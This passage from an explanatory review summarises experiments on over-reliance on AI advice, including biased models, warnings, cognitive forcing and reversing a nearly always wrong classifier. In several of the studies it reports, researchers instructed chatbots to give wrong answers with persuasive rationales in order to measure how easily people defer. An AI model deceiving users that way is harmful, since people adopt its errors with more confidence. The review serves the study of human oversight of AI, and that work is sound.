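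Correll and colleagues showed 83 people the model's verdicts on eight candidates and asked them to judge whether each would pass. One group saw the candidate's profile, the verdict, and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the system. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all of this plus charts comparing the candidate with others and short profiles of three similar candidates. Everything on the screen was true, but none of it revealed the rule. For instance, the profiles of similar candidates gave their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which hid the fact that the model would have failed every Black man among them.

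People with the fullest display agreed with the model on 82.6% of the candidates, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. Each person judged eight candidates, so the difference is about one more agreement per person. People with the fullest display were also more likely to follow the model when it was wrong, and they trusted it more than people with the simplest display did. These are rough estimates because each group had only 27 or 28 people. The fullest display also added several things at once, so it isn't clear which of them was persuasive.

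Nobody described the model's rule correctly. Three people got it partly right, naming race together with something irrelevant such as family income. In the group with the simplest display, 12 of the 28 people reported some problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups, but they couldn't say exactly what was wrong. The researchers also counted 19 comments that called the model fair. One participant wrote that it had "no racial or gender bias".

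The participants don't deserve much blame for this, because eight verdicts fit many different rules and the profiles offered other plausible reasons for a candidate to fail. A person who sees a verdict of "fail" for a Black man with middling grades can attribute it to his grades. To rule that out, she would need to see the model's verdicts on white candidates or Black women with the same grades.

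### Call workers who knew more than the score

In all of these experiments, the researchers planted the errors. Rare evidence from real work comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers answer calls about possible neglect or abuse and decide whether to send each case for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used public records to score each family's risk from 1 to 20. If a child's predicted risk of being removed from home was 18 or higher, the tool marked the investigation as mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

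It later emerged that database queries sometimes returned a zero where a family's record held something else, so some of the tool's scores were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores the workers should have seen and compared them with the scores the workers did see and the decisions they made.

The workers sent 66% of all cases marked as mandatory to investigation, but only 57% of the marked cases that the correct score would not have marked. They did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others. They sent cases that should have been marked as mandatory to investigation at about the same rate whatever number they saw, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too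 low. Scores that were too high made less difference to their decisions, except in the highest band.

The investigations suggest that the workers had good reasons. Among investigated families with scores from 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

The workers were using the tool's scores, or at least the rule about supervisors, and departing from them more often when the scores were wrong. After the tool arrived, they investigated 71% of the cases that the correct score would have marked as mandatory, up from 58% before. This increase is evidence that they weren't simply ignoring the tool, which would have kept its errors from misleading them.

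According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, it probably helped that the workers had heard the call and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They could also open the family's records, where the information that the tool had read as zero was still correct. The tool showed only a number, with no explanation. If it had listed its inputs, workers might have spotted the false zeros, or they might have trusted the list and stopped opening the records.

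The participants in the bar exam study had none of this. They saw one profile at a time and had no second source to check it against, and most had never judged candidates before. The clinicians are a harder case, because they also had evidence that the model did not use, in the symptoms and laboratory results, and had also learned their job without AI. The people in the tissue experiments could see everything they needed on the screen. Practising alone first did not protect them, although 40 images is much less practice than months of answering calls.

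The results differ partly because the researchers made different comparisons. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether workers followed wrong scores less often than right ones. By that test the tissue students did very well, accepting nearly all of the right labels and only about a fifth of the wrong ones. They did badly only in comparison with students who had no AI. The field study has no such comparison for the faulty scores, because the researchers couldn't reconstruct what the glitch would have shown for calls that came in before the tool existed. The workers may have resisted many wrong scores and still decided some of those cases worse than they would have with no score. Many of the scores were also only slightly wrong, whereas the wrong tissue labels and the biased pneumonia predictions pointed to the wrong answer.

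The real stakes may also have mattered. Overlooking an endangered child is a much more serious mistake than misjudging a grid of pink and yellow squares, which gives call workers a reason to open the records even when the score looks reassuring.

The workers' good decisions don't show that they knew the tool was broken. A worker who sends someone to the house after a frightening call, despite a score of 12, may just think the call matters more than the score. The false zeros become obvious only when someone compares the tool's inputs with the records for many families at once, as the researchers did. The bar exam model would have been even easier to expose, because a list of its pass rates by race and gender would have shown 0% for Black men and 100% for every other group.

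## What makes people more likely to reject wrong advice?

A list of pass rates by race would have exposed the problem with the bar exam model, but only to someone who could run it on many candidates. People who see only one case and one piece of advice need other help. Researchers have tried paying them for right answers, telling them how they did, warning them, rewording the advice, and making them decide before seeing the advice.

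Any of these measures could work by making people better at recognising wrong advice, or just by making them reluctant to take any advice. So the amount of correct advice a measure leads people to reject matters as much as the amount of wrong advice.

### Paying people and showing them their results

Payment and feedback together produced the largest improvement. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people, who each solved seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known of these puzzles, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents, but it costs 5.

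People could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to a random selection of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short rationale each time.

| Experiment | Correct without the chatbot | Correct when the chatbot was right | Correct when the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
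| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, with 359 people, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 14 when it was wrong. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting the AI's answer with little scrutiny. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% compared with 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

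The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because people without it got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and many of them presumably gave the same tempting answer. The 14-point fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm, but it includes puzzles where people never opened the chat. If the chatbot affected only the puzzles where people consulted it, its wrong answers lowered accuracy on those puzzles by roughly 27 points.

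In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed more of its correct answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%.

Payment and feedback seem to have worked mainly by getting people to solve the puzzles themselves. Accuracy without the chatbot rose by 22 points, and someone who has worked out that the ball costs 5 cents can tell whether the chatbot's answer is right. But there is no sign in the table that people became better at maintaining their unaided accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. With a wrong chatbot, the paid group scored 19 points below its unaided accuracy, and the unpaid group scored 12 points below. The difference between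 the two drops could be chance, because each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot.

The second experiment shows that people who reject wrong advice don't always find the right answer. Some of its 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Across all three experiments, when people under time pressure consulted a chatbot that was wrong, they rejected its answer and got the puzzle right 6% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 14% of the time. With payment and feedback, those figures were 37% and about 5%.

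Shaw and Nave didn't test payment and feedback separately, so either could have caused most of the increase in people's rejection of wrong advice. Both also require someone who knows the right answers, and a company that has just bought a moderation tool usually doesn't have such a person.

### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

Warning people that an AI can be wrong takes almost no effort and doesn't require knowing the right answers. Vicente and Matute tested several warnings in their tissue task, in which the AI mislabels every sample of one kind. In their first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy.

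In the second and third experiments, some participants read a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The groups without the warning read only that such systems can help reduce human error, which may have made them more trusting than if they had read nothing. The third experiment also had a group that read the warning but worked without the AI.

| Experiment | What people read | Misjudged samples of the mislabelled kind, with the AI | Misjudged later, without it |
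|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that developers should state an AI's error rate rather than its accuracy. The average result was better with "20% wrong" than with "80% correct", but the difference was not significant. A 95% interval for the difference, calculated here from the published averages, runs from about 5 points in favour of "80% correct" to 19 points in favour of "20% wrong". There is stronger evidence that "20% wrong" is better than no information, though that difference was significant only in the second half of the phase with the AI.

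The general warning reduced errors by about 12 percentage points in the second experiment but by only 3 in the third, which used the same text and task. The pooled reduction was about 9 points, with an interval from 1 to 16. In the third experiment, even people who were warned misjudged 32% of the samples that the AI mislabelled, eight times the rate of people who worked alone.

The warned group's errors fell to 15% after the AI was removed. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning stopped people from absorbing the AI's bias, because the warned group no longer differed significantly from the group that had never used the AI. But it didn't differ significantly from the unwarned group either. The warning probably helped people recover, though the third experiment alone doesn't establish this.

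The warnings led people to reject little or no correct advice. For most samples this tells us little, because anyone who ignored the AI could see the right answer. In the third experiment, the samples with 40% dark cells were harder, and the AI labelled them correctly. People working alone misjudged 13% of these samples. People with the AI misjudged 5% if they had read the warning and 3% if they had not, so warned people kept most of the benefit of the AI's correct labels.

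### Giving information instead of instructions

The wording of the advice can matter too. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to respond to eight calls to an imaginary crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police, and were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

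Some participants worked alone, while the others had advice from one of two versions of GPT-2, an early language model. The biased version suggested calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Training this bias into the model took only 2,000 short example sentences. The advice appeared either as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a flag for risk of violence. If the model detected no such risk, the instruction recommended medical help, and participants in the flag format saw no flag.

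People working alone showed no detectable bias. With biased instructions, the odds that clinicians called the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. For non-clinicians, these ratios were 1.55 and 1.72, respectively. With biased flags, none of the four ratios differed significantly from 1.

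The next table shows, as odds ratios, how much a suggestion to call the police raised the odds that people called them. A ratio of 1 means the suggestion had no effect. If someone would otherwise have called the police 30% of the time, a ratio of 2.8 means the suggestion raises that to about 55%.

| Participants | Instruction, unbiased model | Instruction, biased model | Flag, unbiased model | Flag, biased model |
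|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Others | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

Flags did less harm than instructions, but they also helped less. Participants who weren't clinicians did not detectably follow either model's flags, so flags protected them from the biased model by making them ignore advice in general.

The clinicians may have been more discerning. They followed the unbiased model's flags but not the biased model's, though the difference between the two ratios is of borderline statistical significance. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model recommended calling the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. If so, they reacted to the number of flags, and they might have followed a model with the same bias that raised fewer.

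### Making people think before they accept

Deciding before seeing the tool's answer should help people reject wrong advice. Someone who has already written down "harmless" can compare her answer with the tool's, so a disagreement is hard to miss. She is also less open to anchoring, because she formed her own view first.

Deciding first is one form of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting people as they decide so that they think instead of relying on a mental shortcut. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose.

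In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements and estimated how much each would reduce the carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. In a quarter of the meals, the AI failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates, so it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

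Some people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. The three forcing designs made others decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button if they wanted it. The table compares how well people chose the ingredient to remove and combines the three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
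| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, a gain of 19 points, but overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was wrong on only a quarter of the meals, and accuracy on the rest, calculated from the table, fell from about 72% to about 67%. On the meals the AI got wrong, people who had no AI still did much better than people in the forcing groups.

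Buçinca and colleagues also found that people tended to dislike the designs that protected them best. They report that forcing helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, but this depended on the measure. Only those people improved significantly at choosing both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement. People with high and low need for cognition improved by about the same amount at choosing the ingredient to remove.

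Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) found that three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among those low in need for cognition.

In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner and colleagues found that answering before seeing the AI's prediction made people follow more wrong advice. Their 298 participants imagined working in a university's student support office. They read the grades and family background of 15 real students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. The AI was wrong about four of the students. Half of the participants saw its prediction at once, and the rest gave their own answer first. Participants did not learn the right answers during the task.

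The odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high for people who decided first as for the others (p = 0.001). For example, if the others accepted half of the wrong predictions, people who decided first would have accepted about 61%. Across all 15 students, people who decided first agreed with the AI only slightly more often, and the difference was not quite significant. By a rough estimate, most of that difference came from accepting more wrong predictions, so they accepted hardly any more correct ones.

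Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a student were more open to the AI's view. They had a plausible reason to expect the opposite, since bored participants could have stuck with their first answer. The result is based on four wrong predictions, the same for everyone, and on a scenario with nothing at stake. Spillner and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which veterinary radiologists agreed less with an AI when they decided first.

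The results probably conflict partly because the cases were easier to judge in the meal task than in the student task. In the meal task, someone who spotted the rice before seeing the AI's list could tell that the list had left it out. In the student task, people were right only 67% of the time on their own, and when the AI disagreed with them, it was more likely to be right than they were. Deciding first gave them an answer to compare with the AI's, but not a very reliable one. That explains why deciding first might not help in the student task, but it doesn't explain why it did harm.

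Papenmeier's participants also made their own decision before seeing the classifier's, which could have made the bad classifier easier to reject. The student task makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because judging a tweet is much easier than predicting a student's future.

### Keeping the two judgements apart

Berger and colleagues propose giving people no advice at all. In their scheme, a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. Berger and colleagues only simulated this scheme, by combining answers that people in their ten datasets had given without AI help.

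The scheme was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, with an interval from 3.73 to 5.27. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

The gain came from accepting the AI's correct answers more often, not from catching its mistakes. In disagreements, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, about twice as often as people with advice did, but rejected only 47% of its wrong answers, far fewer than people with advice did. When the AI was wrong, the scheme was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice and 17 points less accurate than people alone. The scheme was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

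With a bad classifier, it would do worse than nothing. If each person is right with probability q, the classifier is right with probability a, and all their errors are independent, the scheme's accuracy is:

aq + (1 − a)q² + a(1 − q)q

The terms cover cases where the first person and the classifier are both right, where only the person is right and the second person agrees with her, and where only the classifier is right and the second person agrees with it. Subtracting q, the accuracy of one person working alone, leaves:

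gain = q(1 − q)(2a − 1)

The classifier increases the number of correct labels only if it is right more than half the time, however accurate the moderators are. For moderators who are right on 90% of posts, a classifier with 80% accuracy raises the number of correct labels per 1,000 from 900 to 954. The classifier with 3% accuracy lowers it to 815, because it confirms most of the first moderator's mistakes and lets the second moderator overrule her when she is right.

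The scheme would at least make such a tool easy to notice, because the first moderator would disagree with it on nearly nine posts in ten, and her employer would have to pay for a second opinion on each one.

### Better judgement or more suspicion?

Three of these measures have figures for both right and wrong advice, so we can calculate discrimination (d′) and response bias (c, which is higher when people refuse more advice, whether right or wrong) before and after. The experiments counted following advice differently, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

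| Measure | Discrimination (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Payment and feedback (Shaw and Nave) | 0.3 → 1.2 | −1.0 → −0.8 |
| Cognitive forcing (Buçinca and colleagues) | 0.2 → 0.5 | −0.5 → −0.2 |
| Separate judgements (Berger and colleagues) | 0.4 → 0.5 | 0.6 → −0.3 |

Payment and feedback made people a good deal better at telling right advice from wrong, and only slightly more suspicious of advice overall. Cognitive forcing improved this ability somewhat but also made people somewhat more suspicious, which is why overall accuracy didn't rise. Separate judgements left the ability almost unchanged but removed people's reluctance to accept advice, which is useful with a good AI and harmful with a bad one.

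The effects of the other measures are less clear. Warnings didn't stop people from benefiting from correct labels, so they may slightly improve people's ability to tell correct labels from wrong ones, but their effect was small in one of three experiments. Replacing instructions with flags mostly made people follow advice less, though there is weak evidence that it helped clinicians tell good advice from bad. The evidence is contradictory on whether it helps people to make their own decision before seeing the advice.

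Resolution improved in the tasks where people could find the answer themselves by doing the arithmetic or looking at the plate. Payment can't help someone tell whether a student will drop out if the records don't show it. A moderator can usually judge a post if she reads it properly, so her task is more like solving a puzzle than predicting dropout. She lacks feedback, but her employer could provide some by mixing in posts that several careful people have already labelled and telling her afterwards how she did on them.

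## Is refusal the best response to a classifier that is nearly always wrong?

A moderator who learns from already-labelled posts that her tool is wrong almost every time could stop using it, or she could do the opposite of whatever it suggests. If the only labels are "harmless" and "offensive", a post that the tool wrongly calls harmless must be offensive. If she reverses every label from a tool that is right 3% of the time, she will be right 97% of the time.

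### The information in a wrong label

Information theory measures how much a label reduces uncertainty about the right answer. The unit is the bit, which is what someone learns from the result of one fair coin toss. If half of all posts are offensive, a moderator who hasn't read a post is one bit short of knowing its correct label. Suppose she then sees the label from a classifier that is wrong with probability p, whichever kind of post it is. Her remaining uncertainty is the entropy, H:

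H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

For a classifier that is wrong 3% of the time:

H(0.03) = 0.03 × 5.06 + 0.97 × 0.044 ≈ 0.19

Each label therefore supplies 1 − 0.19, or about 0.81 bits. The formula gives the same result for p and 1 − p, so a classifier that is wrong 97% of the time also supplies 0.81 bits per label. A coin flip supplies none, because H(0.5) is 1. Papenmeier's middle classifier, with 76% accuracy, would supply about 0.2 bits. By this measure, the classifier that people trusted least was about four times as informative as the middle one.

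The calculation depends on balanced classes and equal error rates. Suppose only 3% of posts are offensive and a broken tool calls every post offensive. The tool is 3% accurate, and reversing its labels gives 97% accuracy. But the reversed tool calls every post harmless, so it never catches an offensive one. Neither version helps distinguish offensive posts from harmless ones, because each gives every post the same label.

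### Following, ignoring and reversing

Suppose a moderator is right 80% of the time on her own. The next table shows how often she would be right if she always followed, ignored or reversed the answers of each of three tools.

| Response | Tool with 3% accuracy | Tool with 30% accuracy | Tool with 97% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following | 3% | 30% | 97% |
| Ignoring | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Reversing | 97% | 70% | 3% |

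For this moderator, reversing the tool's answers is better than ignoring them only if the tool is right less than 20% of the time, and following them is better only if it is right more than 80% of the time. Between those rates, ignoring the tool is best, even if it is wrong on 70 posts in 100.

Ignoring the tool and reversing it give the same result when the tool's label differs from hers, because she keeps her own answer either way. The results differ only when the labels match. If her errors and the tool's are independent, she and the 3% tool will choose the same label for about 218 posts in 1,000, and she will be wrong on 194 of those. If she reverses the tool, she changes her answer on all of these posts, which corrects 194 mistakes and spoils 24 right answers. Her total rises from 800 correct labels to 970.

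Papenmeier's participants had many chances to reverse the bad classifier's labels. Anyone doing so would have changed every wrong first label that the classifier agreed with, but participants changed only 7% of them. Hardly anyone seems to have reversed the classifier's labels, which fits with their low ratings of its predictability.

### Has anyone tested reversal?

Searches found no study that directly tested whether people can learn to reverse an AI classifier that is nearly always wrong. The nearest experiment is in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025). In the first of its two studies, 30 people directed a simulated self-driving car through a city with blocked roads. At each junction, a digital agent suggested a direction and gave a reason. About 30% of the time, it suggested the opposite of the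 best direction, and its reason contained a clue that the suggestion was wrong, such as a mention of the weather.

The researchers had trained participants to recognise these bad reasons, so someone who spotted one could go the other way. People made fewer mistakes when the reasons were sentences than when they were highlighted images or decision trees. But the agent was right most of the time, and people needed to do the opposite of what it suggested only at particular junctions. So the study tests whether people can recognise bad suggestions after training, but doesn't show whether they would discover for themselves that a system was nearly always wrong.

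In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used an adviser with a much worse record. Psychology students answered two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant built on GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for a particular answer to each question. For some students, it argued for the wrong answer on all of the first four questions. On the fifth, it argued against every student's own answer.

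The table shows how often students adopted the assistant's answer to the fifth question. In some groups, the assistant gave a one-line hint instead of having a conversation.

| Fifth question | Told the right answer after each question? | Assistant wrong on the first four | Assistant right on the first four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure, conversation | Yes | 61% | 95% |
| Student unsure, conversation | No | 89% | 90% |
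| Student sure and right, conversation | Yes | 21% | 67% |
| Student sure and right, conversation | No | 48% | 38% |
| Student sure and right, hint | Yes | 6% | 25% |
| Student sure and right, hint | No | 16% | 19% |

Four errors made students much less willing to follow the assistant when they received feedback, but its record made no significant difference when they didn't. Even with feedback, 61% of students who were unsure of their answer changed their minds because of an assistant that had been wrong every time. The assistant's fifth answer in that experiment was right for about half of the students, so following it wasn't always a mistake. Reversing that answer would also have been right only about half the time.

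Because the assistant always disagreed on the fifth question, the results can't show whether students ignored its answer or reversed it. The earlier questions could have shown this, because the assistant that was always wrong had agreed with each student on two questions that the student had answered confidently and incorrectly. A student who was reversing the assistant's answers would have changed their own on those two questions, but Jones and colleagues reported persuasion only for questions where the assistant disagreed.

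Students also had trouble telling why the assistant was wrong. In the first experiment, they recognised that it often said incorrect things, rating the frequency 5.6 out of 7. But they thought it about equally likely that it was mistaken (5.7) and that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9). Reversing the advice is safe for as long as an adviser knows the answer and argues for the opposite, but an adviser that doesn't know the answer will sometimes be right by luck.

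### Misleading advisers and backwards cards

People have also faced human advisers with a reason to mislead them. In *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* (Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues, 2014), 16 pairs of men played a betting game. One man, the player, predicted whether blue or green would win each round. A pie chart showed him the true odds, from 55:45 to 75:25. The other man, the adviser, received a tip that was right 80% of the time and then held up a blue or green card. The adviser's pay sometimes gave him a reason to help and sometimes to mislead, and the player knew their interests might differ.

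The researchers modelled what a player learns on three levels: whether the current advice is right, how inclined the adviser is to give good advice, and how quickly that inclination is changing. After each round, the player revises his beliefs in proportion to how much the result surprised him, and revises them more when he is less certain of them. This model explained players' choices better than simpler ones that ignored changes in the adviser's intentions. To place a bet, the player combines his opinion of the adviser with the chart:

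belief that the advised colour will win = w × (adviser's estimated accuracy) + (1 − w) × (chart's probability for that colour)

Here w is the weight a player gives to advice, which averaged 0.39. The model allows a player to bet against the advice. If a player with that weight thinks the adviser is right 20% of the time, and the chart gives the advised colour a 55% chance, he puts the chance of that colour at 0.39 × 0.20 + 0.61 × 0.55 = 0.41, so he should bet on the other one.

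Three of the 16 advisers said afterwards that they had tried to confuse their players from the start, and they were the only advisers to reach their highest bonus. Their players gave the advice an average weight of only 0.19 and relied almost entirely on the pie chart. This was sensible, because the advice was right 56% of the time and supplied only about 0.01 bits of information. If the advisers had contradicted every tip, their advice would have been right 20% of the time and supplied 0.28 bits, and players could have reversed it to be right 80% of the time. An adviser who wants to do harm should therefore be unpredictable instead of always lying.

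Three players are too few to show how people usually treat a misleading adviser. In *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues (2024) had 39 people play a later version of the game twice, two weeks apart. Most measures of how an individual used advice, including the weight, had poor reliability between sessions.

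A control task in the 2014 experiment comes closer to an inverted classifier. The adviser wore a blindfold and drew his card from one of six decks. Some decks were right 80% of the time and the others 20%. Players could see which deck each card came from and knew that the decks differed in accuracy. They didn't know how large the differences were, or that each deck's accuracy stayed the same. A player who learned which decks were usually right could have followed those, reversed the advice from the others, and been right about 80% of the time.

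Players were right 64% of the time. Ignoring the cards and always betting on the larger slice of the pie chart would have been right about 65% of the time, so the cards don't seem to have helped. Diaconescu and colleagues don't report how often players bet against the cards, and players may have failed to learn which decks were good, not only which were backwards. Still, they didn't take advantage of almost 200 rounds with feedback, which is far more practice than most users of a bad tool would get.

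### Ignoring advice can be hard too

Refusal can also be hard to carry out. In *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt ran four experiments in which people made estimates after seeing advice they had been told was useless. People still moved their estimates towards the advice, even after the researchers accounted for deliberate use of it. The researchers attribute this to anchoring, and found that the effect did not depend on how good the advice was.

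*Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2023) tested how people respond to a simulated AI fact-checker that is no more accurate than chance. In the study, 300 Americans rated how true ten health statements were, before and after seeing the checker's verdicts, about half of which were wrong. Even when the checker gave no explanation, more than half of the participants moved their ratings towards its verdict. They had some reason to follow its verdicts, because they believed they were testing a tool for detecting misinformation and did not learn the right answers until the end.

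People can adjust an estimate or a rating slightly, but they can only keep or switch a label that has two options. A slight influence may therefore make a moderator less confident without changing her answer. This may partly explain why only 6% of students followed the one-line hint after seeing the assistant fail four times, although they were also very sure of their own answers.

Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, measured how much people lose by using advice badly. In two experiments, 89 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, saw an artificial adviser's judgement and confidence, gave a final answer and then learned the right one. They did 54 rounds with each of seven advisers in turn. The researchers compared the participants' answers with those of an ideal Bayesian, a model that made the best use of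 everything the person had seen so far.

The advisers were about as accurate as the participants on average, so giving equal weight to both judgements would have been reasonable. In the first experiment, people gave the adviser's judgement a weight of only 0.36. Their final accuracy was 12 points below the ideal when the adviser was 20 points more accurate than they were, but only one point below when the adviser was 20 points less accurate. In the second experiment, the researchers told people their own accuracy and each adviser's, and people still gave advice a weight of 0.35.

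People therefore lose little by ignoring a weak adviser but a lot by ignoring an informative one. A classifier that is nearly always wrong is informative if its user knows how to interpret it. The experiment can't show whether people would learn to do this, because none of its advisers consistently pointed away from the right answer. When measuring the advice's influence, Zonca and colleagues also excluded final answers that moved well away from the advice.

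### When reversing is a bad bet

A moderator who ignores the 3% tool gives up 17 percentage points of accuracy, because reversing its labels would raise her accuracy from 80% to 97%. She may still be right to ignore it, because reversing is safe only if she knows that the tool is almost always wrong. Reversing the 30% tool would lower her accuracy from 80% to 70%. Comparing a tool's labels with her own over 15 posts won't easily show her which tool she has, because she would agree with the 3% tool about three times and with the 30% tool about six times.

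She could find out much faster by testing the tool on posts with known labels. If it is wrong on all 14 of 14 randomly chosen posts, she can be fairly confident that reversing its answers beats her own judgement, because a tool that is wrong 80% of the time would get all 14 wrong less than 5% of the time. Few moderators have such posts, and one who does might reasonably send the results to the developers instead of working with a backwards tool.

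The developers might then repair the tool without telling her. If she continued to reverse its labels, her accuracy would fall from 97% to 3%. Suppose the tool is still inverted for a share s of the posts she handles and works properly for the rest. Reversing every label gives an accuracy of:

0.97s + 0.03(1 − s) = 0.03 + 0.94s

This is above 80% only if s is more than about 0.82. If the repair comes halfway through 1,000 posts, she gets 500 right by reversing the tool's answers and 800 by ignoring them. She would soon notice the change if she kept judging posts herself, but reversing saves her work only if she stops reading them.

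Reversing also works less well with more than two categories, because knowing that a label is wrong no longer identifies the right one. Suppose a tool sorts posts into three equally common topics, is right 3% of the time and spreads its errors evenly. If she rejects its answer and picks one of the other two at random, she will be right 48.5% of the time. With ten topics, she will be right about 11% of the time. Each label from the ten-topic tool provides only about 0.05 bits of information about the topic, compared with 3.03 bits from a tool that is right 97% of the time. The exception is a tool that always makes the same swaps, such as calling every sports post politics and every politics post music. A complete table of its swaps would make it as useful as a good tool, but someone would have to work out the table first.

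Refusal is therefore usually the safer response for a moderator who can judge posts well. Her accuracy stays at 80% whether the tool is inverted, bad or recently repaired. The developers can make better use of the information in its wrong labels. They can test it on labelled posts, find out whether someone swapped the labels in training, and correct the fault for every user.

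## Does uniform distrust of a bad system show that trust is calibrated?

Users were sensible to distrust the classifier with 3% accuracy, since few could have known that it was safe to reverse its labels. Their average trust was low whether the classifier came with faithful highlighting, random highlighting or none. This isn't enough to conclude that people's trust follows a system's quality and that explanations don't distort it, because the averages may hide changes that the questionnaire couldn't register, or people who reacted in opposite ways. They also don't show whether people would trust a better classifier by the right amount.

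### How low could the scores go?

A floor effect occurs when scores are so close to the bottom of a scale that they can't fall much further. If trust in the bad classifier was that low, annoying highlighting could not have lowered it much further, and the three groups would have looked alike for that reason alone.

The questionnaire makes this more likely, because seven of its 19 questions are not about this tool. Under the scoring formula in Papenmeier's thesis, scores can range from 0.74 to 4.74. But a person who answers those seven questions neutrally can only score between 1.47 and 4.00, a range of about 2.5 points instead of 4, whatever she thinks of the tool.

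Without highlighting, trust in the bad classifier averaged 2.02, about 0.55 points above that practical floor. Highlighting lowered trust in the best classifier by about 0.3 points, and average trust in the bad one could have fallen by a similar amount. But people who already gave it the worst possible answers could not have rated it any lower.

A floor also tends to reduce the spread of scores, but the standard deviations for the bad classifier (0.40 to 0.55) were about the same as for the other two. This isn't conclusive, because the seven general questions would make people's scores differ even if everyone gave the tool the lowest marks. The floor may have hidden a small drop in trust but probably not a large one.

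This objection doesn't affect the finding that highlighting failed to *raise* trust, because the scores could have risen by about two points.

### Did the people behind the averages agree?

If nearly everyone distrusted the bad classifier, nearly all the individual scores should be below 2.74, the score for giving only neutral answers. The thesis gives averages and standard deviations instead of individual scores. If the scores followed a bell curve, about five of the 98 users scored 2.74 or more, which suggests that distrust was widespread.

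The spread looks larger when compared with the differences between classifiers. If we pick one random user of the bad classifier and one of the middle classifier, both without highlighting, the user of the bad one will report more trust about one time in five, under the same bell-curve assumption. When the comparison is with a user of the best classifier, this still happens about one time in ten. Some of this overlap comes from the general questions, but it means that one person's score is weak evidence of which classifier they used.

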